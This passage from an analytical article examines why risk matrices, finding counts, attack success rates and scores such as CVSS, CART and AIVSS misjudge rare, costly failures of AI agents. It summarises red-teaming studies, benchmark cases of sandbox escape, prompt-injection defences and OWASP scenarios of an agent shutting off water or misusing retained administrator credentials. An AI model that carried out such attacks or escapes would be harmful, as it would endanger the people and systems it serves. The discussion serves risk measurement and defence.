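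Their main example is a drilling matrix with six levels on each axis and three possible accidents. The user multiplies the two level numbers to get a score. Some companies number the levels upwards, so that 6 is worst, and others downwards, so that 1 is worst. Of the 30 papers, 25 numbered upwards and five downwards.

| Accident | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
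|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20, ranked first | 2 × 3 = 6, ranked second | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15, ranked second | 4 × 2 = 8, ranked third | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12, ranked third | 5 × 1 = 5, ranked first | $2.5 million |

The blowout moves from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. It also ranks first by expected loss, using a middle value for each range and assuming a blowout costs $50 million.

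If a and b are the upward numbers, the downward ones are 7 − a and 7 − b, and their product is 49 − 7(a + b) + ab. The ranking changes because this new product depends on the sum of a and b as well as on their product. This illustrates Stevens's point about ordinal scales, since renumbering the levels keeps the order on each axis but can change the order of the products. Adding the two numbers would avoid this particular fault, because the downward sum is always 14 minus the upward one.

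Moving the borders between levels also changed the ranking. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability level at 1% or less and made each later border a fixed multiple of the one before. Loss of well control ranked first when the multiple was 2.15 but last when it was 2.20, because its 10% probability then fell just below a border instead of just above it. Raising the multiple to 2.25 put the blowout's probability just below a border too, and the blowout dropped from joint first to last. Companies also defined the same words differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another.

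Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, rejects the drilling example as a "fool's errand". Talbot, who assesses security risks professionally and promotes software for doing so, argues that "well-control issues" is a bundle of risks with different causes, which no tool could rate properly. Talbot also thinks that a matrix is bound to fail if its scores are multiplied. This second objection is fair and resolves the problem with numbering, but not the problem with borders, since an estimate close to a border can fall on either side whether the user multiplies or adds.

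### A top level with no ceiling

The worst severity level in the drilling matrix starts at $20 million and has no upper limit. Thomas and colleagues note that the matrix would put a loss of $20 million in the same level as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP. Losses in the level below, which runs from $5 million to $20 million, can differ by a factor of four at most, while those in the top level can differ by a factor of 2,500, or more if a worse accident happens. All the matrices in the study left the top severity level open.

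If losses have no natural ceiling, the top of the scale is the worst place to group losses of different sizes together, because a few cases there can outweigh everything else. Suppose that 99 incidents cost $1 million each and one more costs $2 billion. Overstating each of the 99 by a factor of four would add about $300 million to the total, while mistaking the $2 billion loss for a $20 million one would remove $1.98 billion.

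A top severity level with no upper limit can also reverse a ranking. In another example from the oil study, a 5% chance of losing $250 million falls in a yellow cell, with an expected loss of $12.5 million. The largest risk in the red cells is a 45% chance of losing $25 million, with an expected loss of $11.25 million. Both losses are in the top severity level, so only likelihood determines which colour each gets, and the company would deal with the red risk first even though its expected loss is smaller.

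If losses have no maximum, Cox's theorem leaves yellow as the only possible colour for the cell with the lowest likelihood and the highest severity. That cell contains risks of every size, from almost nothing to more than any red risk the company has listed. Colouring it green would make some green risks larger than red ones, and colouring it red would make some red risks smaller than green ones. Yellow in Cox's scheme is mainly a buffer between the other two colours, so the cell where a rare disaster belongs has the least informative colour.

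A top level with no upper limit also hides improvements. Suppose a company limits what its agent can pay out, and the worst possible loss falls from $500 million to $30 million. The severity rating on the drilling matrix's scale would not change. The Critical band in CVSS can hide improvements in the same way.

### Krisper's 24 problems

Krisper collected 24 problems with risk matrices and grouped them by the step of an assessment in which they arise: four in choosing what to rate, eight in rating it, four in combining the ratings, six in ranking the results and two in making decisions. The problems are easier to evaluate when they are grouped by cause instead.

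Replacing a quantity with a level causes compression and reversal, and it also removes any record of how sure the rater was. A confident estimate and a wild guess look the same once both are rated "medium". Other problems come from arbitrary choices about how many levels to use, where to put the borders between them, and whether to add or multiply ratings. Krisper writes that under a car safety standard, one borderline rating can move a product out of the strictest safety class and halve the work of developing it, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to argue about the rating.

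A third group of problems comes from the raters, who avoid the ends of a scale, read the same words differently and change their minds from day to day. In the six oil papers with enough data to check, 83% of the probability ratings were in the middle levels. Talbot argues, plausibly, that most of the risks that remain do belong in the middle, because organisations have usually dealt with their frequent disasters already and don't bother to record trivial risks.

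The remaining problems would affect almost any method. An assessor can overlook an important factor, or wait years to find out whether a rating was right, and Krisper admits that quantitative methods share both problems. The 24 problems also overlap somewhat, since correlated factors are listed once under choosing what to rate and again under combining the ratings. Krisper, who was developing a quantitative tool at the time, wants to replace matrices altogether, but the list is a weaker argument for doing so than its length suggests.

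### The case for keeping matrices

Cox's 2008 paper recommends using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements that went into them, rather than giving them up. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning them entirely, provided that the colours inform a decision rather than determine it.

Logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the last, remove some of the errors. Vatanpour and colleagues mention a proposal by the analyst E. S. Levine to use them. Suppose each level of likelihood and of severity is ten times the one below, and the user adds the two level numbers. All risks with the same total then lie within a hundredfold range. A risk whose total is at least two higher than another's cannot be the smaller risk, although totals that differ by one can still be in the wrong order. The ranking is crude, but the user knows how wrong it can be, which is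 impossible with levels defined only by words. This guarantee fails in an open-ended top level, so the scale needs enough levels to cover the largest loss anyone thinks possible.

Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, which recommends matrices but also lists their limits. One limit is that users cannot add risks up, for example by deciding that some number of low risks equals a medium one. Turning a severity tally into a single score therefore goes against the standard.

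Talbot's broader defence is that competent assessors first research threats and their consequences, then use the matrix to set rough priorities, and decide what to spend in a separate step. Where assessors work this way, the defence answers many of Cox's complaints. It is less of an answer in the case of the finance director, who sees only the ratings. Talbot's other argument, that many successful organisations use matrices, is weak because unsuccessful organisations may use them just as much.

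Defenders also say that matrices get people talking. Julian Talbot (2018) wrote that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but they concede that any method that starts a discussion of risks will help. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented their work in 2013, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, and he answered that matrices lead to "the wrong conversation".

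### How people read a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested how well matrices communicate risk to members of the British public. The researchers based their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of dangers such as floods. The register has five levels of likelihood and five of impact, and each likelihood level stands for probabilities about five times higher than the last.

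In the first experiment, 1,426 people answered questions about imaginary flood risks. Each person saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells got bigger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. Everyone did well on eight simple questions, such as how likely risk A was. Another 18 questions asked people to compare risks, such as which flood measure had reduced a likelihood the most. On these, readers of the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and readers of the paragraph averaged 7.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only readers of the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than readers of the paragraph, and they averaged just 7.75.

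The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, compared two ways of numbering the levels. Half the participants saw levels labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last, but the average score was 7.61 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the labels that rose fivefold. Most of the advantage remained after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer just by reading the fivefold labels.

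Whether people saw a matrix or plain text mattered much less. Among people who got the multiplying numbers and a separate key, readers of plain text averaged 10.91 and readers of the standard matrix 10.32. When the researchers put the explanations in the matrix or the text instead of a key, matrix readers averaged 10.86 and text readers 9.19. With the simple questions included, both kinds of matrix had a small overall lead over text. The test may have put matrices at a disadvantage, because each one showed only one or two risks and most participants had never used one before. A matrix might be more useful for comparing twenty risks.

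The result for the labels probably matters most for severity ratings. People still did badly when the labels went up in ones, although they had just read that each level was five times the previous one. The labels "low, medium, high, critical" have no numbers, and readers of an audit are seldom even told that the steps between levels may be large.

Colours can distort decisions as well. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports later studies in which people preferred changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform rather than persuade. A security team with the same bias would work on a flaw it could move from High to Medium and neglect one that would stay Critical even if the team cut the possible loss by 90%.

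## Why counts and averages say little about rare large losses

Security teams usually count their findings after rating them. Even if every rating were perfect, the count would depend on how hard the testers looked and how they separated one flaw from another. Totals and averages are also unreliable guides to losses when a single loss can dwarf all the others.

### What a count depends on besides danger

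Testers find more flaws if they test for longer. If they find flaw i with probability pᵢ on any day, the expected number of flaws found after n days is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the agent's flaws. Suppose an agent has 20 minor flaws, each with a 10% chance of being found on any day, and one disastrous flaw with a 1% chance. A five-day audit finds about eight of the minor flaws on average, and a 20-day audit finds about 18. The short audit has a 5% chance of finding the disastrous flaw, and the long one has an 18% chance. A company that pays for the longer audit therefore gets a worse-looking count for the same agent, and either audit will probably miss the disastrous flaw.

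A measured failure rate can depend even more on who does the testing than on how long the testing lasts. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system in which one AI model, the challenger, writes the attacks and another, the judge, decides whether the target model failed. In one experiment, seven models took turns as challenger and judge against the same target, Kimi K2.6. Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77% across the 49 combinations. The choice of challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge for 5.6%. When the researchers replayed a fixed set of prompts instead, the rate was between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. The system deliberately runs more of the kinds of test that a target has already failed. Zhang and colleagues warn that their rates reflect what the search finds, and that failures in real use may be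 more or less common.

A limit on how many issues a reviewer may list can determine the count. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three office scripts each. They then had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, review the nine scripts and told it to list at most five issues per script. It listed 45, so it must have reached the limit on every script. Each model therefore had 15 findings before duplicates were merged. The counts would have been the same if one model's scripts had contained six flaws each and another's had contained sixty.

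Claude Code then merged the 45 findings into 17 classes of flaw. ChatGPT's code had 13 of them, Copilot's 14 and Gemini's 12. Kahn and Hastings conclude that no model was safer than the others. They may be right, but a capped count is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Counts also depend on the unit chosen. *Agents on the Patch Path* searched GitHub's security advisories for fixes that carried traces of AI coding agents. The results could be counted as 534 links between advisories and traces, 498 advisories, or 440 code changes. The paper then removed 29 advisories because the search had mistaken two people named Devin for the AI agent of that name.

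Changes in reporting can also look like changes in danger. GitHub's reviewed advisories numbered between 3,376 and 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025, and 10,492 in 2026 by late September. One project, openclaw, accounts for 629 of the 2026 advisories, while most projects have only one in the whole database. Open-source software is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, and more people searching with better tools could produce the same rise. A spike in 2022 came largely from GitHub importing old records.

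### Severe on paper, seldom exploited

After the removals, *Agents on the Patch Path* covers 469 advisories on flaws in all kinds of software. The advisories rate 49 flaws Critical and 200 High, 53% in total, so a severity tally would suggest that more than half are urgent.

The researchers also had values from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) for 369 of the flaws. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The median was 0.35%, and only two flaws were above 10%. Other advisories from the same months had almost the same profile, with 50% rated High or Critical and a median EPSS value of 0.34%. The contrast between severity ratings and EPSS values therefore has little to do with AI's part in the fixes.

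The highest EPSS value was 82%, more than 230 times the median. A team that patched in order of EPSS would start with that flaw, while one that relied on the severity tally would have 249 flaws tied for first. The tally doesn't show how likely each flaw is to be exploited or how large the loss would be. EPSS doesn't measure risk either, because it ignores how much damage an attack would do and how a particular company has set up its software. A flaw with a 0.3% chance of exploitation could still deserve the most attention if it could bankrupt the company.

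### Weighted sums

An obvious improvement is to give severe findings more weight. Kahn and Hastings call unweighted counts misleading and compare two flaws from their study to explain why. Server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker use a script to reach a company's internal network, scores 9.3 on CVSS. Dead code, which no longer runs but complicates repairs, scores 4.8. When they added up the CVSS scores for each model's code, the totals differed by less than 10%.

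By these weights, however, two pieces of dead code (9.6) count for more than one way into the internal network (9.3). Typical CVSS scores differ by only a factor of two or three, so their sum usually depends mostly on the number of findings. Kahn and Hastings also multiplied each class's score by the number of models it affected, and found that 11 of the 17 classes made up about 80% of the total. If all the classes had equal weight, any 11 would make up 65%. Weights based on financial losses could put most of the total in a single class.

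CART combines four ratings of each failure:

Risk score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

The judge rates severity, blast radius (how far the damage spreads) and reproducibility from 1 to 5, and its own confidence from 0 to 1. In the experiments, failures that scored 4.2 or higher got top priority. Zhang and colleagues invite users to change the weights, and suggest, for example, that a consumer product may need more weight on severity and a repeated audit more on reproducibility.

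Such changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge rates two failures of the purchasing agent. A redirected payment gets 5 for severity, 4 for blast radius, 2 for reproducibility and 0.6 for confidence. A crash gets 3, 3, 5 and 1 on the same measures.

| Weights, in the order of the formula | Redirected payment | Crash | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 (default) | 3.75 | 3.80 | Crash |
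| 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 (stress on severity) | 4.05 | 3.60 | Redirected payment |
| 0.25, 0.15, 0.40, 0.20 (stress on reproducibility) | 3.25 | 4.20 | Crash |

Under the default weights, going from the mildest severity to the worst adds 1.4 points, going from the least to the most reproducible adds 0.8, and going from no confidence to full confidence adds 1.0. If two failures spread equally far, one with the mildest severity that testers can repeat at will and the judge is sure about can outrank one with the worst severity that happened once and left the judge very unsure. This ranking makes some sense for deciding which report an engineer should look at first, but it works badly for finding rare disasters, which are hard to reproduce almost by definition.

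The weights also have a limited effect on a model's average risk score. A test that the target passes scores 0 and a failure scores between 0.8 and 5, so the average risk score is the failure rate multiplied by the average score of a failure. The two measures can disagree. On one set of tests, Grok 4.3 failed more often than Kimi but had a lower average risk score. They mostly agreed, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the results are consistent. But if the worst failure can count for only about six times as much as the mildest, the average will usually resemble a plain count.

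### Attack success rate

Researchers often summarise an agent's security by its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed. Like a simple count, this rate gives every successful attack the same weight.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 155 cases in which someone has tampered with the files and instructions that the agent relies on. For each case, a program records yes or no for whether the agent did the unsafe thing. Seven cases involve damage to the integrity of output files, and four involve an escape from the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agent. Attacks would succeed 4.5% of the time against an agent that failed only the seven file cases and 2.6% of the time against one that failed only the four escape cases, so the second agent would look safer.

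The number of cases in each category therefore acts as a weight. Jin and colleagues spread the cases almost evenly over six types of risk, with 25 to 27 in each, which is sensible for learning what kinds of attack work. A yes-or-no check is also easier to reproduce than a judge's opinion of severity. But a buyer may mistake the lower success rate for lower losses.

### Two agents over 10,000 tasks

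Suppose two agents each carry out 10,000 tasks. Agent X fails 100 times, and each failure costs $1,000. Agent Y fails twice, and one failure costs $1,000 while the other costs $5 million.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 2 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.02% |
| Total loss | $100,000 | $5,001,000 |
| Mean loss per task | $10 | About $500 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of tasks | $1,000 | About $50,000 |

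Expected shortfall is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. For 10,000 tasks, that is the 100 most expensive. For X, each of these cost $1,000. For Y, they are the two failures, which cost $5,001,000 in total, and 98 tasks that cost nothing, so the average is $50,010. The result depends on the share chosen. Over the worst 10% of tasks, the average falls to $100 for X and about $5,000 for Y, and over all tasks, expected shortfall equals the mean.

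Y fails one-fiftieth as often as X but loses fifty times as much in total. Mean loss therefore ranks the two correctly, while failure rate does not. Averages mislead when they leave out the size of the loss, as an average of pass-or-fail results does, or when they are averages of ratings that stop at 5 or 10. Even the mean loss doesn't show how losses are spread. If Y had failed only once, at a cost of $100,000, its mean loss would have been $10, the same as X's. But a small company could probably absorb a hundred losses of $1,000 over a year more easily than one loss of $100,000 in a day.

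Neither the mean nor expected shortfall reflects a large loss that has not happened yet. Suppose Y's $5 million failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on each task. About 37% of 10,000-task periods will then contain no such failure. If Y's only failure in one of those periods is the $1,000 one, its mean loss is 10 cents, its expected shortfall is $10, and it beats X on every row of the table.

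### A defence built around the tail

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply this reasoning to a defence for agents. They argue that most runs of an agent cause almost no loss while a few cause a great deal, so an average can hide the severe ones. If a disaster has probability ε and causes a loss C, the expected loss is about εC, which can be small even when C is enormous.

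Their defence checks each step before the agent takes it. It generates several possible outputs for the step, estimates the loss from each using a set of rules and a language model, and takes a weighted average of the worst losses, with the most weight on the largest. This measure is related to expected shortfall. All the steps in a task share one safety budget, and the defence rejects a step if its weighted average exceeds the remaining budget.

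The main results are mostly success rates. Across four models, the defence cut the average success rate of prompt injection through outside content from 48.6% to 29.7%. For malicious instructions placed directly in the user's prompt, it cut the rate from 76.9% to 45.2%. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with a plain average, the success rate of direct attacks on one model, GPT-5.2, rose from 48.4% to 77.8%. This is decent evidence that focusing on the worst outcomes stops more attacks. But a success rate only counts attacks, so it can't establish that the defence stops the ones that cause large losses.

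One chart does plot how high the estimated cost climbs in the rarest cases, and the defence keeps it much lower than four alternatives do. However, the estimates appear to come from the same scorer that the defence uses to decide which steps to reject, so rejecting high-scoring steps would naturally leave few high scores. A comparison based on money lost, or on another measure of harm that the defence did not use, would be much more convincing.

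### Heavy tails

How much a count misleads depends on how quickly large losses become rare. The Pareto distribution is a standard model of losses that have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme loss falls off slowly. It gives the probability that a loss L exceeds some amount x as

P(L > x) = (m / x)^α, for x of at least m

where m is the smallest loss and α is the tail index. Exceeding a loss ten times as large is 10^α times as unlikely, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 3 and the smallest loss is $1,000, one loss in a billion exceeds $1 million. If α is 0.7, about one in 126 does.

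The mean of the distribution is αm / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. When the mean is infinite, the average of past losses keeps rising as data accumulate and never settles on a value, because occasionally a new loss is larger than most of the earlier ones combined.

Losses from cyberattacks have very heavy tails. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 American cyber insurance claims with recorded losses. Half of the claims it analysed cost more than $83,000, a tenth cost more than $920,000, and the top 2.5% cost more than $5 million. Verizon declined to publish the average but puts it in seven figures, so the average exceeds at least nine claims in ten. Carrier Management (2025), a news site for insurers, reports a similar spread in claims collected by the company NetDiligence. Those claims ranged from under $1,000 to over $500 million,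 and eight exceeded $100 million.

Several studies have estimated the tail index of cyber losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two with estimates between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports estimates mostly below 1 across business sectors for losses from 2008 to 2020.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims to identify over 150 events that each hit more than one organisation. They measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85. If losses are proportional to the number of victims, each tenfold size range contributes between 1.4 and 2 times as much expected loss as the range below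 it. The smallest events, which make up most of the count, would then contribute the least to total expected loss.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that nobody can be certain that real data come from a distribution with an infinite mean, and that analysts can avoid the problem by cutting off the tail at some ceiling. The purchasing agent, for example, cannot pay out more than its owner's accounts contain. But the average then depends largely on the ceiling chosen. With α at 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1,000, capping each loss at $1 million gives a mean of about $24,000, and capping it at $1 billion gives about $208,000. The median is about $2,700 in both cases.

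The figures also depend on which losses were recorded. The median loss in public records is now almost $3 million (Cyentia Institute, *2025 Information Risk Insights Study*, 2025), about 36 times the median in Verizon's claims. Verizon warns that its figures are minimums because insurance policies have limits, and these limits affect the largest losses most. All this evidence concerns companies that suffered cyberattacks, so losses caused by AI agents may follow a different distribution, although an agent with access to email and payments can cause many of the same kinds of loss.

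### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. If an agent passes n tests without a failure and n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n.

A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the testers cannot tell which from this test. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would need about three million clean runs. Agent Y would probably pass the shorter test, because with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5 million failure on each task, it has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one. That result would not rule out an average loss of up to $15,000 per task from this failure.

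The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the tasks the agent will be given in use. An attacker who keeps looking for inputs the testers did not try violates the second assumption, and the real failure rate can then exceed the bound.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A tester can learn more from a clean run by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method has four steps:

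1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model will show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has a p of about 0.001, although a single try would probably look safe.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and puts the extreme values on a convenient scale.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory predicts that the tail of many distributions will be close to such a line.
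4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. The score there, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They did not test what happens when the prompts in real use differ in kind from the test prompts.

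Later tests have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related forecast that worked well on 7,725 harmful requests, made up of 309 requests in 25 paraphrases each. The researchers used a random 30% of these to make the forecast and the other 70% to check it. Paraphrases of the same request must have landed in both groups, so the forecast was hardly ever tested on an unfamiliar kind of request.

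In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test of the original method, using real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 other prompts.

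They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight far beyond the data, which is false if the tail is heavier or lighter than the method allows for. The other is that the test prompts include every kind of prompt that produces the worst results. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts that stood in for real use usually contained at least one. No line fitted to the ordinary prompts' scores could have predicted how the model would respond to the optimised ones.

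Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the worst scores fell closer to the line. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about three. They also warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

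Another approach is to generate rare failures more efficiently. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling towards half-written answers that look likely to end in a failure. This estimates rare failure rates better than plain repeated sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum object that provoking many severe failures could itself be dangerous, particularly if the system under test can act on the world.

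Forecasts of this kind are more informative than a failure count of zero, but they are hard to check. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, calls evaluating such extrapolation "inherently difficult", because the data lack the events needed to test it. The forecasts also cover only how likely a behaviour is, so a company would still have to estimate how large a loss the behaviour could cause.

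### When a count is good enough

Total loss is the number of failures multiplied by the average loss per failure. Counting failures can therefore show which of two agents loses more if their failures cost about the same on average, testers searched both equally hard, and very large losses are rare enough for the average to be stable. Suppose an agent's failures cost $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $500. A hundred independent failures will cost about $100,000, give or take $5,000, so the count predicts the total quite well.

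Comparisons between two versions of the same agent often nearly meet these conditions, if the testers use the same attacks and the same rules for merging duplicates. If the new version misspells half as many addresses as the old one, it is probably better at handling addresses. Counts are also the right measure of workload, since somebody has to deal with each of 469 advisories, even if most of them describe flaws that would do little harm.

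An agent's owner can sometimes limit how large losses can get. If a hard limit had capped every loss at $1,000, Agent Y's two failures would have cost $2,000, compared with Agent X's $100,000, and ranking the agents by number of failures would have given the right order.

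## How deployment context changes the severity of a flaw

A payment limit is part of an agent's deployment context, which means the tools, permissions, data, connected systems and human checks around the agent. The same flaw can be a nuisance in one context and ruinous in another. The purchasing agent's tendency to obey instructions in incoming email shows how:

| Part of the context | Milder deployment | More dangerous deployment |
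|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can only draft replies | The agent can pay invoices |
| Permissions | It can pay known accounts up to $1,000 | It can pay any account any amount |
| Memory | It forgets each email once it has answered | It stores a planted instruction and follows it for months |
| Connected systems | Only the agent uses its supplier records | Ten other offices pay suppliers from the same records |
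| Human checks | An employee phones suppliers about new bank details | Nobody checks |

An auditor would describe the flaw in the same words in every deployment context. CVSS's environmental metrics can record some of the differences between contexts, but they don't cover an agent's memory or how much it does without approval.

Security specialists increasingly treat permissions as a danger in themselves. Constantin (2026) reports that OWASP moved "excessive agency", its term for giving a system more power than its task needs, from sixth to third in its 2026 list of risks for language model applications. An agent's deployment context can also change after an audit. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses the term "authority drift" for changes such as a new tool that can write data, wider credentials or fewer approvals. Any of these can make an agent more dangerous while its model and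 code stay the same.

Some direct evidence suggests that permissions matter more than how often an agent uses a tool. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues ran an agent with add-on skills in an isolated environment and collected 261,891 lines of logs (*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, 2026). Nearly all the confirmed attacks involved tools that run commands, write files, install skills or start other agents. Read-only tools had almost none, although the agent used them heavily. Part of this is true by definition, because nobody can inject a command through a tool that cannot run one. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several years old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

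### The AIVSS formula

AIVSS is the main attempt to put deployment context into a severity score. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, and the software security company Spektion still gave 0.8 as the version in the middle of the year. The score takes two steps:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
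- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

OWASP gives the example of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaw might have a CVSS score of 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, but it would be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP therefore starts from the CVSS score and raises it part of the way to 10 based on the agent's properties.

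The assessor rates each of ten properties 0, 0.5 or 1, and the factor sum is the total of those ratings. The last two columns give OWASP's ratings for two of its worked examples. In the first, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the water supply. In the second, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them without further checks.

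| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Water | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone in critical systems | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 1 | 1 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts drive actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on broad signals from them | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
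| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can tell why it acted | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its tools or code | 1 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **7.5** | **8.0** |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if neither is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are written in plain language and attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. This sensible default avoids the problem with CVSS's threat metric, which can lower the rating of the purchasing agent's email flaw to Low.

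The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.00, and an assessor who wants a lower value has to show that the safeguards work.

### A city's water and an administrator's credentials

With the default multipliers, the two cases come out as follows:

| | Water supply | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 6.9 (Medium) | 8.7 (High) |
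| Distance from 10 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Uplift | 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26 | 1.3 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 1.01 |
| AIVSS score | 9.2 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) |

AIVSS rates the water case two bands above Medium, which is an improvement. But it still scores a city's loss of water below a credentials flaw whose damage, by OWASP's own rating, stays within one system. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, which would make the two cases a tie, but even a tie probably understates the severity of the water case.

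The water case starts with a lower score mostly because the attack is harder. The attacker needs a trusted laptop on the local network, while anyone with an ordinary account can exploit the credentials flaw. The size of the disaster does little to offset this, because CVSS's highest rating for lost availability is "high", whether a company loses a server or a city loses its water.

The rating of the water case also conflicts with OWASP's own instructions. Assessors are supposed to count harm to every system the compromised agent can reach, but the rating includes no harm outside the agent. Counting the water supply as a separate system would raise the CVSS score above 6.9, the top of the Medium band, and make the case High before the uplift.

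On the other hand, two of the factor ratings look too high. OWASP gives the water agent a full point for self-modification because it overrides its safety configuration, but the rubric gives only half a point to an agent that can change only its own prompts and configuration. The full point for multi-agent coordination rests on the agent's links to pumps and other equipment, but the rubric illustrates that rating with swarms of agents. With 0.5 for each, the factor sum is 6.5 and the score is 8.9, which is High. If OWASP can be one severity band off on its own example, other assessors will probably disagree at least as often as the CVSS raters in Wunder's study did.

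### Crowding under the ceiling

OWASP works through ten cases, one for each of its core risks:

| Case | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the agent that directs other agents | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical |
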